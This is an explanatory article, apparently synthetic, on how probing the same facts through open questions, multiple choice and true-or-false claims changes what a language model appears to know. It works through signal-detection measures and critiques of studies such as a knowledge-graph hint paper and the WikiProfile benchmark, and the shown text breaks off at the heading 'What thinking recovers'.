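# Question Answering and Entailment-Style Probes of the Same Facts: How the Test Format Changes What a Language Model Appears to Know

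## Facts, question formats and scores

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It also picks up facts from the enormous number of sentences it is trained on, and can later state many of them without consulting a document or search engine. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its trained weights alone.

An evaluator can test a language model's factual knowledge in two main ways. In generative question answering, the model reads a question and must produce the answer with no options or source text. In claim verification, it reads a complete statement, again without evidence, and must judge it true or false. The two tests often give different counts of the facts a model knows, and claim verification usually gives the higher count. The difference between how well a model verifies answers and how well it produces them is called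 the generation-verification gap. To interpret this gap, it helps to know how much information about the answer each test gives the model and how each test is scored.

### What it takes to know a fact

Nobody has settled what it takes for a language model to know that Paris is the capital of France. The philosophical paper *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) finds no clear definition of the kind of knowledge a model might acquire, or of the conditions for attributing it to a model. Researchers use working rules instead. The most common, given in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), is that a model knows a fact if it can correctly answer the corresponding question.

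The same fact can be tested with many questions, and a model's answers may conflict. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) imagines a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Whether this model knows the capital of Germany depends on which of the paper's five definitions of knowledge, all taken from philosophy, is used. One of the more demanding definitions requires the model to believe whatever follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, it affirmed that platypuses are mammals, denied that mammals lay eggs, and affirmed that platypuses lay eggs. By the demanding definition, it therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals, though it does by a looser one that requires beliefs that lead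 to correct predictions most of the time. Professionals also disagree about whether models know things. In a survey by Fierro and colleagues, 54% of philosophers said that present models do not and 11% said that they do, compared with 31% and 34% of computer scientists.

For measurement, the dispute is over how many tests a model must pass. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two tasks that begin with the Wikipedia passage the fact came from. It knows the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions in a set that varies the phrasing and tests the fact in both directions. Success means that more than half of the model's gradable replies are right. A model can therefore encode a fact without knowing it. Likewise, any claim that a model "knows"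 a certain percentage of a set of facts describes its replies to a particular test.

### LAMA, and question answering as a format

The most permissive rule counts a fact as known if the model gets it right in at least one wording. It dates to September 2019, when *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced a test called LAMA. They took facts mostly from databases that store them as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They wrote a template for each relation, hid the object, and had the model rank about 21,000 words as candidates for the gap. They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first.

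BERT-large, the best of the models tested, ranked the right word first for 32% of the facts in the largest set, T-REx. A guesser that ignores the subject and always names the most common object for the relation would score 22%. The gap was much wider on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", where BERT-large scored 74.5% and the guesser less than 2%, so the model was clearly using something about the particular country or city in those cases.

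Petroni and colleagues call their LAMA scores a lower bound on what a model knows, because another template might have brought out more. They are right about the templates, but guessing also raises the scores. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), later researchers found that BERT could guess some LAMA answers from shallow cues in the wording, and that its accuracy fell steeply when they added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) still uses the test to check that training on anonymised text keeps facts out of a model. A three-billion-parameter Llama model trained that way scored 3.8%, against 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart.

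Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argued in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* that question answering is a way of posing a problem, not a task in its own right. "What's the fastest route to the hospital?" and "Who killed JFK?", for example, have little in common except that both are questions. Their test is whether every question in a dataset could be replaced with a number without losing anything. If the questions all read "When was [person] born?", they could be, because the dataset is only a list of people paired with one numbered relation. Gardner and colleagues would call this slot filling. By that standard, "What is the capital of France?", generated from a triple, is slot filling too. If the question is only a format for the fact, an evaluator can present the same fact in another format and see what changes.

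### One fact in five formats

The table shows the triple (Paris, capital of, France) in the five forms that matter most. LAMA would hide France and show "Paris is the capital of ___", but the table reverses the relation so that the answer is Paris throughout.

| Format | What the model reads | What it must supply | How the evaluator grades it | What blind guessing earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | "The capital of France is ___." | The missing word | Does "Paris" rank first among the candidate words? | About 1 in 21,000 with LAMA's word list; far more for a guesser who knows the common answers |
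| Open question | "What is the capital of France?" | The answer, in its own words | Comparison with a reference answer, by a program, a person or another model | Close to nothing |
| Four-option question | The same question, with Berlin, Madrid, Paris and Rome | A choice | Comparison with the key | 25% |
| True-or-false claim | "Paris is the capital of France", or a false counterpart such as "Berlin is the capital of France" | "True" or "false" | Comparison with the key | 50%, if true and false claims count equally |
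| Premise and hypothesis | "The French president works in Paris, the nation's capital." Then: "Paris is the capital of France." | Whether the first supports the second: yes, no or maybe | Comparison with the key | 33%, if the three labels are equally common |

Of the five formats, the open question is the hardest to grade. "Paris", "the city of Paris" and "That would be Paris, on the Seine" are all correct, but string matching may mark some of them wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, graded trivia answers by string matching and then checked 1,200 of the grades by hand. The false-match rate, for wrong answers marked right, was 1.3%. The missed-match rate, for right answers marked wrong, was 30.1%, chiefly because the lists of acceptable answers were incomplete or the model's answers were long-winded. Missed matches lower the generative score but cannot affect a true-or-false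 score, so grading errors alone can produce a generation-verification gap.

Recent tests often use a second language model to grade answers, as Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) do for the 1,000 short factual prompts in *SimpleQA Verified*. This helps with differences in spelling and phrasing, but researchers still have to decide how to score partly correct answers. Calderon and colleagues let their grader mark an answer as correct but at the wrong level of detail, and they exclude such answers from the score. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which covers questions with several verified answers, has a separate grade for partial recall but fails any reply that includes an incorrect answer.

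Four-option questions avoid all this, but they show the model the right answer alongside three wrong ones, called distractors. An evaluator can score the letter that the model picks or compute the probability the model assigns to the text of each option by itself. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the two procedures across 22 models. Blind guessing yields 25% only if the guesser cannot tell the options apart, and sometimes a model can. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) lengthened options in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, without adding anything that would help answer the questions. The score of a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, rose from 60% to 89% when the right option was the long one and fell to 36% when a wrong one was. A model may also pick the least implausible option without being sure of any, which *Improving Cross-Format Robustness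 in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) lists among the known weaknesses of multiple choice.

Scores on true-or-false claims also depend on which answers the evaluator allows. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 judge claims without evidence and allowed "Not Enough Evidence" as a verdict. The model gave that verdict for nearly half of the claims. If they had required it to choose true or false, some of those abstentions would have become correct answers, through knowledge or luck. Zhao and colleagues guard against luck by pairing each true claim with a false one and giving credit only when the model judges both correctly. Random guessing then scores 25%, the same as on a four-option question, and answering "true" every time scores zero.

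The fifth format's name tends to obscure how it differs from the others. In an entailment test, also called natural language inference, the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must say whether the first supports the second. The task needs no knowledge of France if the premise and the hypothesis are both "Lyon is the capital of France", because the right answer is yes even though the statement is false. Most "entailment-style" probes of knowledge are actually claim verification, in which the model gets no premise and judges a bare statement using what it learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) rightly distinguishes factual correctness from faithfulness to supplied evidence. A verifier of factual correctness that reads "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" must return a probability that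 the sentence is true, using only the model and the sentence.

It is also easier to turn entailment items into questions than the reverse. Gardner and colleagues point out that any entailment item can become a question with yes, no or maybe as its answer, whereas turning questions into entailment items requires inventing false hypotheses, which easily carry biases. The same concern applies to true-or-false claims. "Berlin is the capital of France" may be much easier to reject than "Lyon is the capital of France", so the choice of false claim will affect the score.

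### Hits, false alarms and leanings

A model that judges claims can reject true statements or accept false ones, so describing its performance takes two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of true statements it accepts, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false statements it accepts. Accuracy combines the two according to the test's mix of true and false statements, and can be worthless. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of how models judge claims about where a photograph was taken, notes that a model that rejects every claim is perfect on the false items. Similarly, a model that accepts every claim gets full marks on a test made up only of true statements.

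Balanced accuracy is the usual first repair. It averages the hit rate with the share of false statements rejected, (H + 1 − FA)/2, and gives 50% to any model that replies without regard to the statement, whatever its habit. It does not reveal which way a model leans. For that, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint sounds and images. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the idea. Suppose each statement gives rise to some amount of apparent truth, more on average for true statements than for false ones, but with overlap. The model says "true" whenever the amount exceeds a threshold. Two quantities then describe it:

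d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above the mean. So z(0.5) is 0, larger shares give positive values and smaller shares give negative ones. Sensitivity, d', is the distance in standard deviations between the average true statement and the average false one. If d' is 0, the model cannot tell true statements from false ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The model leans towards "true" when c is negative and towards "false" when c is positive.

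If a model accepts 80% of true statements and 12% of false ones, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.12) is −1.175, so d' is 0.842 + 1.175, or about 2.0, and c is −(0.842 − 1.175)/2, or about 0.17. The model separates true from false fairly well and is slightly reluctant to say "true". A second model, with the hit rate of 0.9332 and false-alarm rate of 0.3085 from Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, also has a d' of 2.0, but its c is −0.50. On a test of true statements alone, the second model would beat the first by 93% to 80% because it says "true" more readily, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it knew more. Balanced accuracy is 84% for the first model and 81% for the second, because a strong bias in either direction slightly lowers the score.

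Real models differ in this way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formulas to a different yes-or-no decision, whether a situation calls for using a software tool. The models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b seldom calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it most of the time, often when it should not.

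The formulas have two problems. If a model accepts every true statement or no false ones, z is infinite and the evaluator must adjust the rates. One common method adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total number of true statements and of false statements. The more serious problem is that d' is independent of the model's leaning only if the two bell curves are equally wide, and an evaluator cannot check this from a single pair of rates. Cacioli found unequal widths in all 42 conditions of an experiment with three models. That experiment used the probability a model gave to its own answers, not its judgement of claims put to it, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is enough reason to be cautious about small differences in d'.

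If the assumption holds, the theory also predicts how a score should change when the format changes but the knowledge does not. The model in the example has a d' of 2.0 and a balanced accuracy of 84% on single claims. If it sees a true claim and a false one side by side and has to pick the true one, it should be right about 92% of the time, because it can compare the two and needs no threshold. If it has to judge both claims correctly one at a time, as Zhao and colleagues require, it should succeed on about 70% of the pairs, provided its errors on the two claims are independent.

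## Knowledge-graph facts probed by questions and by true-or-false claims

A knowledge graph is a database of triples that link up wherever they share an entity. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions with Unseen Entities*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) put facts from such a graph to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both as questions and as claims. The model passed the question probe for 110 facts of one kind and the claim probe for 446. At face value, it recognises about four times as many facts as it can produce. However, much of that difference could come from how they set up the claim probe, which readers can check in several ways using the paper's own tables.

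### Hints that the model already knows

The paper is mainly about hints. Its questions take two steps. To answer "Team owner Tom Gores won the Championship in what year?", a model has to connect Gores to the basketball team he owns, the Detroit Pistons, and then connect the team to the year. A model that fails such a question may succeed when given the hint that Gores owns the Pistons. Yan and colleagues think a hint can help even if the model already holds the fact in it, much as a reminder helps a person recall a name. They call this awakening. To demonstrate it, they had to rule out the ordinary explanation, that the hint gave the model new information, so they needed to find out which hints the model already knew.

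The researchers began with 1,000 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, which draws on the knowledge graph Freebase, and 3,000 from a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHop. Each model tried every question three times without help, each time at a random temperature (a setting that controls how random its replies are). They kept the questions that the model got wrong all three times. For these, they took hints from the graph, discarded any that contained the answer, and asked the model whether the rest were true. They call this natural language inference, but it was claim verification, because the prompt had no premise. They asked about each claim three times, again at random temperatures, and counted the fact as stored in the model only if all three replies were "True".

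The model then retried each original question with the first step of the path as a hint. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 39.2% of the 446 ComplexWebQuestions items correctly, up from 0%. The 0% baseline exaggerates the gain because the set included only questions the model had already failed, and it would get some of those right on another attempt even without a hint. With ten predictions allowed instead of one, the model reached the right answer for 30.7% of the questions without a hint and 56.3% with one, which is probably a fairer measure of the effect.

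In an appendix, they replaced the claim probe with a question probe. They turned each hint into a question, perhaps "Which team does Tom Gores own?", and counted the fact as stored if the model named the right entity, which gave the count of 110. (Their text gives 436 for the claim probe, but three of their tables have 446, so 436 is probably a misprint.) They interpret the difference to mean that answering a question takes a more complex use of knowledge than judging a claim. That may well be true, since a claim already supplies the answer, but these counts are poor evidence for it.

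### Like-for-like counts

The 446 and the 110 count slightly different things. Yan and colleagues used six kinds of hint, and their main results include only the questions for which the model passed all six, so that all six could be compared on the same questions. That common set contains 446 questions and appears with identical scores in the main results and the appendix. The question-probe counts, including the 110, are separate for each kind of hint. Another of their tables gives separate counts for the claim probe too, so the two probes can be compared properly.

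| Kind of hint | Example, put into a sentence | Passed as a question | Passed as a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step on the path to the answer | Tom Gores owns the Detroit Pistons | 110 | 467 |
| Another fact about the starting entity | Tom Gores founded Platinum Equity | 67 | 467 |
| Another fact about the middle entity | The Detroit Pistons' mascot is Hooper | 22 | 467 |
| The same relation between other entities | RB3, LLC owns the Greenville Drive | 49 | 467 |
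| A roundabout link from start to middle | Tom Gores is an agent, and so are the Detroit Pistons | 27 | 446 |
| The type of the starting entity | Tom Gores is a sports team owner | 16 | 467 |

For the first kind of hint, the comparison should therefore be between 110 and 467. Some other rows are far more lopsided, and grading must be part of the reason. "What is Tom Gores?" has many correct answers. A model that replied "a financier", which is another fact in the same graph, would be marked wrong if the expected answer was "sports team owner". The count of 110 is probably too low for the same reason, though questions about team ownership have fewer alternative answers.

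In the claim column, five kinds of fact, from mascots to company founders, all have a count of 467, while their counts in the question probe range from 16 to 110. The researchers may have tried the other hints only on questions whose first-step hint had already passed, in which case the model accepted all 467 claims of four further kinds and 446 of the roundabout ones. Or 467 may be the number of questions with a usable hint, and the model accepted nearly every claim. Either way, the model rejected very few claims. On 2WikiMultiHop the counts vary more, from 890 to 1,668, but gaps in the graph could explain that as easily as rejections by the model.

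These counts are also a poor basis for ranking models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, has 390 first-step claims, compared with the smaller model's 467, most likely because it answered more questions unaided and so had fewer left to probe. The base version of the small model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, has only 186. Yan and colleagues attribute this to its poor grasp of instructions. If they are right, the probe measures the ability to follow instructions as well as knowledge.

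### A test with no false statements

Yan and colleagues cannot tell whether a model that accepts nearly every claim knows the facts or just tends to answer "True", because they took all their claims from the knowledge graph and assumed they were all true. They can calculate a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate, so a model that always answered "True" would pass.

Asking three times offers some protection against guessing, because a model that answers yes or no with equal probability will pass a claim it knows nothing about only one time in eight. But repetition doesn't help if the model consistently agrees with whatever it is shown, and at low temperatures its replies hardly vary anyway. The same problem arises in question answering. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that a model repeats, in meaning if not in wording, in all 15 further random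 samples. Three identical replies show that the model's response is stable, but it may still know nothing about the claim.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, had already dealt with this in a very similar experiment. They too turned triples into claims, asked about each one three times and took the majority reply. But they added 2,000 false claims to 2,000 true ones, making the false ones by replacing an entity or relation with a random one. They also allowed the reply "I don't know", which LLaMA-2-70B gave to 3,536 of the 4,000 claims. It would have got some of those right by luck if it had been forced to choose.

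A test set also needs more than a handful of false statements. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) had five models judge 1,386 facts from the knowledge graph YAGO, 99% of which are true. They warn that such a set can inflate the scores of models that tend to accept everything. They score true claims by F1, which combines the share of true claims that a model accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. When the models were given no evidence, the best one scored 0.92, lower than the score of about 0.99 that a program would get by always answering "True".

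### How many accepted claims were known?

Simple algebra shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the claims and accepts all of those, and that it accepts each claim it does not know with probability f. The share that it accepts altogether, a, is then

a = k + (1 − k)f

and solving for k gives

k = (a − f)/(1 − f)

This is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. Their general version replaces the 1 in the denominator with the share of known claims that the model accepts, which may be lower. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the general version to scores that one language model gives another, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in much the same way as above.

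Yan and colleagues do not report how many claims they tested, so the table uses 500 as an illustration. It shows how many claims the model would really know, for the published count of 446 and for the like-for-like count of 467.

| Chance of accepting an unknown claim (f) | Known, if the model accepted 446 | Known, if the model accepted 467 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 446 | 467 |
| 0.125 (a coin flip for each of three replies) | 438 | 462 |
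| 0.5 | 392 | 434 |
| 0.8 | 230 | 335 |
| 0.86 | 114 | 264 |

Random guessing barely changes the result, because the three-reply rule filters out most of the guesses. A strong leaning towards "True" changes it much more. At an f of 0.86, only about 114 of the 446 accepted claims are known, and the gap between the two probes nearly disappears. To reach that f with three independent replies, the model would have to answer "True" 95% of the time to a claim it knew nothing about. If it had accepted 467 claims, f would have to be about 0.92 to give the same result. The required f also depends on the total number of claims. If the model had accepted 467 out of 620, an f of 0.70 would be enough.

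When f is high, a small error in it changes the estimate a lot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as its denominator shrinks, and at an f of 0.86 the denominator is only 0.14. With 446 claims accepted, moving f from 0.85 to 0.87 cuts the estimate from 140 known claims to 85. The estimate also assumes that the model accepts every claim it knows. If it accepted only 95% of them, the estimate at an f of 0.8 would rise from 230 to 307.

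It is unclear whether f was near 0.86. The prompt's single worked example was a false claim, that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, which may have discouraged automatic agreement. Shami and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on a more balanced set called FactBench. Their scores imply that with the plainest prompt it accepted about two-thirds of the true claims and under a fifth of the false ones. A more structured prompt cut its F1 on true claims from 0.73 to 0.52, so the model's tendency to accept claims under one prompt does not reliably predict its tendency under another. The model also accepted far more claims in the experiment with hints.

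Including a false counterpart for every claim would have done much to show how much of the gap between the two probes was real. Suppose a model rejects the false counterpart of every fact it knows, and accepts true and false claims equally often when it doesn't know the fact. Its false-alarm rate is then (1 − k)f, where k is the share of facts it knows and f is the rate at which it accepts claims about the rest. Subtracting this from the hit rate leaves k. If the model accepted 446 of 500 true claims and 336 of their false counterparts, it would know 110 of the facts, the same number the question probe found. If it accepted only 50 of the counterparts, it would know 396, and most of the gap would be real. The calculation would be unreliable, however, if the model could reject the false claims without knowing the facts.

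### The 81 questions that passed both probes

Yan and colleagues also compared the two probes on the 81 questions whose first-step hint had passed both. Once it had the hint, the model answered 24 of these questions (29.6%) according to the question-probe column and 25 (30.9%) according to the claim-probe column. They conclude that on the same set of questions the two probes "detect comparable amounts of accessible knowledge".

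The agreement between the two columns shows only that the last step gives similar results when repeated. Both columns contain the same 81 questions with the same hints, and the model answers them by the same procedure. Which probe a hint passed earlier cannot affect the outcome, so any difference between the columns comes from randomness in the model's replies. The results are not always similar, though. Of the 38 shared questions whose hint had the same relation between other entities, the model answered eight in one column and five in the other.

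Of the 110 facts that the model could produce, 29 are not among the 446 that it accepted. If judging a claim were just an easier way to show the same knowledge, nearly all of the 110 should be there. The restriction to the common set can account for at most 21 of the missing facts, the difference between 467 and 446. So if both probes started from the same questions, the model named the right entity for at least eight facts but did not answer "True" three times in a row when judging them.

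The overlap is also about as large as chance would produce. If passing one probe were independent of passing the other, the expected overlap would be 110 × 446 divided by the number of claims tested. The paper does not report that number, but it cannot have been much above 620, because in another experiment the same model answered 37.9% of the 1,000 questions unaided. The expected overlap is 98 for 500 claims and 79 for 620. The actual overlap of 81 therefore gives little sign that the claim probe picked out the facts that the model could produce. The calculation is rough without the exact total, but it counts against treating the 446 as more of the same sort of knowledge as the 110.

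Awakening does not depend on the claim probe. The model could produce the hint itself for 110 questions, and adding the hint raised the share of these questions with a right answer among ten predictions from 20.0% to 48.2%. These hints are much less likely to have given the model new information.

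## Wikipedia facts: stored, recalled and recognised

A model's habit of answering "True" doesn't help it on a multiple-choice test. Calderon and colleagues tested models on the same facts with both open and multiple-choice questions to find out why models get factual questions wrong. A model may never have stored the fact, which they compare to an empty shelf, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to access it, which they compare to a lost key.

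### Ten tasks for each fact

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts that Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed another Scottish band, Love and Money, with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Each fact has ten tasks. Two begin with the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. In one, the model continues the text, and in the other, it answers a question about what comes next. Four tasks are open questions without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the name that comes later in the passage (Paterson), and two reverse questions ask for the name that comes first (Love and Money). Each direction has one question worded much like Wikipedia and one in everyday language. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of the open questions, with four options each.

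Calderon and colleagues gave these tasks to 13 models, with and without thinking (the text a model produces before its final answer). They collected eight replies each time, about 4.5 million in all. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the open replies, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. Other researchers look for unexpressed knowledge in a model's internal states, but this method needs only replies, so it also works on models whose weights are secret.

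Faulty questions matter more than usual here, because one bad open question out of a fact's four is enough to make a known fact count as unknown. The researchers dropped a fact if a web search suggested that any of its questions was ambiguous. They also hand-checked 237 facts on which each of four leading models had failed at least one question, and removed 43. In another sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, they found three more errors, so such errors probably cause a few of the remaining failures.

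### Five profiles

The table gives the percentage of facts in each of the five profiles for five of the models. The models always did the two encoding tasks, which include the passage, without thinking.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
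| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

The strongest models tested, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro cannot recall 26% of the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 cannot recall 34%. Even with thinking, they cannot recall 11–12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, now limits how many factual questions the best models get right.

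They also conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. From the smallest Gemma3 model to the largest, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. But a model can have a recall failure only on a fact it has encoded, and the largest model encodes five times as many facts as the smallest. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fall from about 90% to 41%, so recall also improves a great deal with size.

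Thinking can also change which model recalls more facts. GPT-4.1 recalls more directly than GPT-5, but GPT-5 leads by about seven points when recall with thinking is included.

### Either of two against all of four

The two definitions would produce a gap between storage and recall even if a model did equally well on every task. Suppose it has a 90% chance of passing each task, and its results on different tasks are independent. It then passes at least one of the two encoding tasks for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts, and all four open questions for 0.9⁴ = 66%. An evaluator would report that the model had stored nearly every fact but could not recall a third of them.

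Results on the same fact are correlated in practice, because a model has seen some facts far more often than others. The size of the artefact depends on how strong the correlation is. If the model passes every task for 90% of the facts and fails every task for the rest, both figures are 90% and the gap disappears. If it always passes or fails both phrasings of a question together, but its results in the two directions are independent, it knows 81% of the facts.

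Of the facts GPT-5 encodes, it passes both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. If the two directions were independent, it would pass all four questions for about 61% of encoded facts. If every fact that passed in reverse also passed directly, it would pass all four for 74%. The actual figure is 61.6 out of 95.3, or about 65%, which is much closer to the figure for independence.

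Out of every 100 facts GPT-5 encodes, it therefore fails about 18 only in reverse, 9 only on the direct questions and 8 in both directions. If Calderon and colleagues had asked only direct questions, the failures would have dropped from 35 to 17, so about half of GPT-5's recall gap comes from also requiring the reverse direction. Requiring this of a model that "knows" a fact is defensible, but the encoding tasks don't require it, since both ask for the later name.

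Three of the paper's robustness checks are relevant to the problem. The most useful one raises the pass mark from more than half of the gradable replies to more than 99%, which in practice means all of them. The strongest models still encode nearly all the facts, so their high encoding scores do not depend on facts that barely passed the original mark.

The researchers checked whether phrasing mattered and found no significant difference between the two wordings of a question across 104 statistical tests. But they compared overall results, which can hide differences on individual facts. A model could pass 90% of the questions in each wording while failing on different facts.

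The third check shows that eight replies estimate a model's score on a single task to within about half a percentage point. But chance still affects the results for individual facts, and it affects encoding and knowing in opposite directions. A question that a model gets right 70% of the time will pass the majority rule in about 81% of runs of eight replies. If all the tasks for a fact were like this, the model would count as encoding the fact in 96% of runs and as knowing it in only 42%.

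WikiProfile allows a fairer comparison. One encoding task is essentially a direct question with the passage placed before it, so an evaluator could compare that single task with the direct question alone. Any remaining gap would be due to the passage, which might remind the model of a stored fact or help it guess. The researchers chose facts they judged hard to guess, and Gemma3-1B, which encodes only 14% of them, evidently gets little help from the passages, though a stronger model may be better at guessing.

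### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalls 84.6% of the popular facts it encodes and 63.3% of the rare ones it encodes, a gap of 21 points. These results suggest that the best models store most rare facts, whereas earlier researchers usually took poor performance on such facts as a sign that models had no room to store them.

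Gemini-3-Pro seems to fail at recalling rare facts more often than at encoding them. Out of 100 rare facts, it fails to encode about 5 and encodes but cannot directly recall about 35. The contrast between a narrow gap and a wide one is weaker evidence, because an easy test shrinks differences and a hard one widens them. If success rates on individual questions were 96% and 89%, and the answers were independent, the rates for getting all four right would be 85% and 63%, almost exactly the recall figures. The rates for succeeding on at least one of two tasks would be 99.8% and 98.8%.

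Rarity affects storage more than recall when measured by the ratio of failure rates. Gemini-3-Pro is eleven times as likely to fail to encode a rare fact as a popular one (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall one it has encoded (36.7% against 15.4%). Page views are a rough measure of a fact's rarity, since a popular page can contain an obscure fact.

### Reverse questions and the reversal curse

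The reverse questions test an older finding. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", where A was a name and B a description. When given the description, a model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Some researchers took this to mean that models do not grasp that "A is B" implies "B is A".

When models have to produce the answer in WikiProfile, all except Gemini-2.5-Flash recall fewer facts from reverse questions than from direct ones. In multiple choice, reverse questions are easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no link from B to A should fail reverse questions in any format, so the reversal curse must be a failure of recall. They call the multiple-choice tasks verification or recognition,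 though the model picks among options rather than judging a single claim.

The pattern holds across all facts, not just the encoded ones. Looking only at encoded facts could favour the direct questions, because both encoding tasks have the same answers as those questions. The pattern also holds within each type of answer, such as people or places. Random guessing doesn't explain the multiple-choice scores, since a guesser would get more than half of eight replies right on only about 3% of questions.

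The options are harder to rule out as an explanation. The reverse question about Bobby Paterson mentions Friends Again, which is also one of its three distractors, so a careful reader can discard that option without knowing anything about Paterson. Reverse questions may also need extra detail to have a single answer. The question about which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival adds that Paola Cortellesi directed it, and a model could pick the right title because it knows her films. Since the options and clues differ between directions, it means little that some models find reverse multiple choice slightly easier. The disappearance of the large disadvantage that reverse questions have in the open format matters more.

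Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious objection in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on the same kind of invented facts and tested them in both formats. These are their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The open scores measure how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the reply. In multiple choice, guessing scores 25%.

| Order in training | What the question gives | Open question | Four options |
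|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name, then description | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description, then name | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The second row matches Calderon and colleagues' finding that the model can hardly ever produce the name but usually picks it from a list. The last row is surprising because the supplied options make the model appear to know far less. When the description came first in training, the model can produce the name from the description, but it does little better than chance at picking the same name from four options.

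Lin and colleagues attribute the results in both rows to models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. They asked several models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, and 71–100% of those facts had a name as their subject, depending on the model and the type of question. A model can go through the four names, recall the description that follows each one and choose the match, but only if the name came first in training. In one case where the description came first, the model attributed an underwater symphony to the wrong person on the list and chose that person. Training for 20 passes through the data rather than three did not help, and adding example questions helped only with the people in the examples.

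On this account, the 78% in the second row is ordinary forward recall, and the same could be true of WikiProfile. The options in its reverse questions are the names that come first in the passage, so a model can start from "Love and Money", recall the bassist and check whether he is Paterson. This requires only a link from A to B. The multiple-choice results therefore show that a model can use the fact when it is given both names, a weaker conclusion than Calderon and colleagues draw.

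Later work supports the view that models understand inverse relations but leaves open whether they store the reverse link. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to word order in training, because they largely disappeared when models saw facts in both orders. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse. The methods worked only when the model had to predict the name that came first during training, and the models' internal representations looked more like two separate entries than one shared fact. If the same is true of ordinary models, one that fails a reverse question may have stored the fact in only one direction.

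### What thinking recovers

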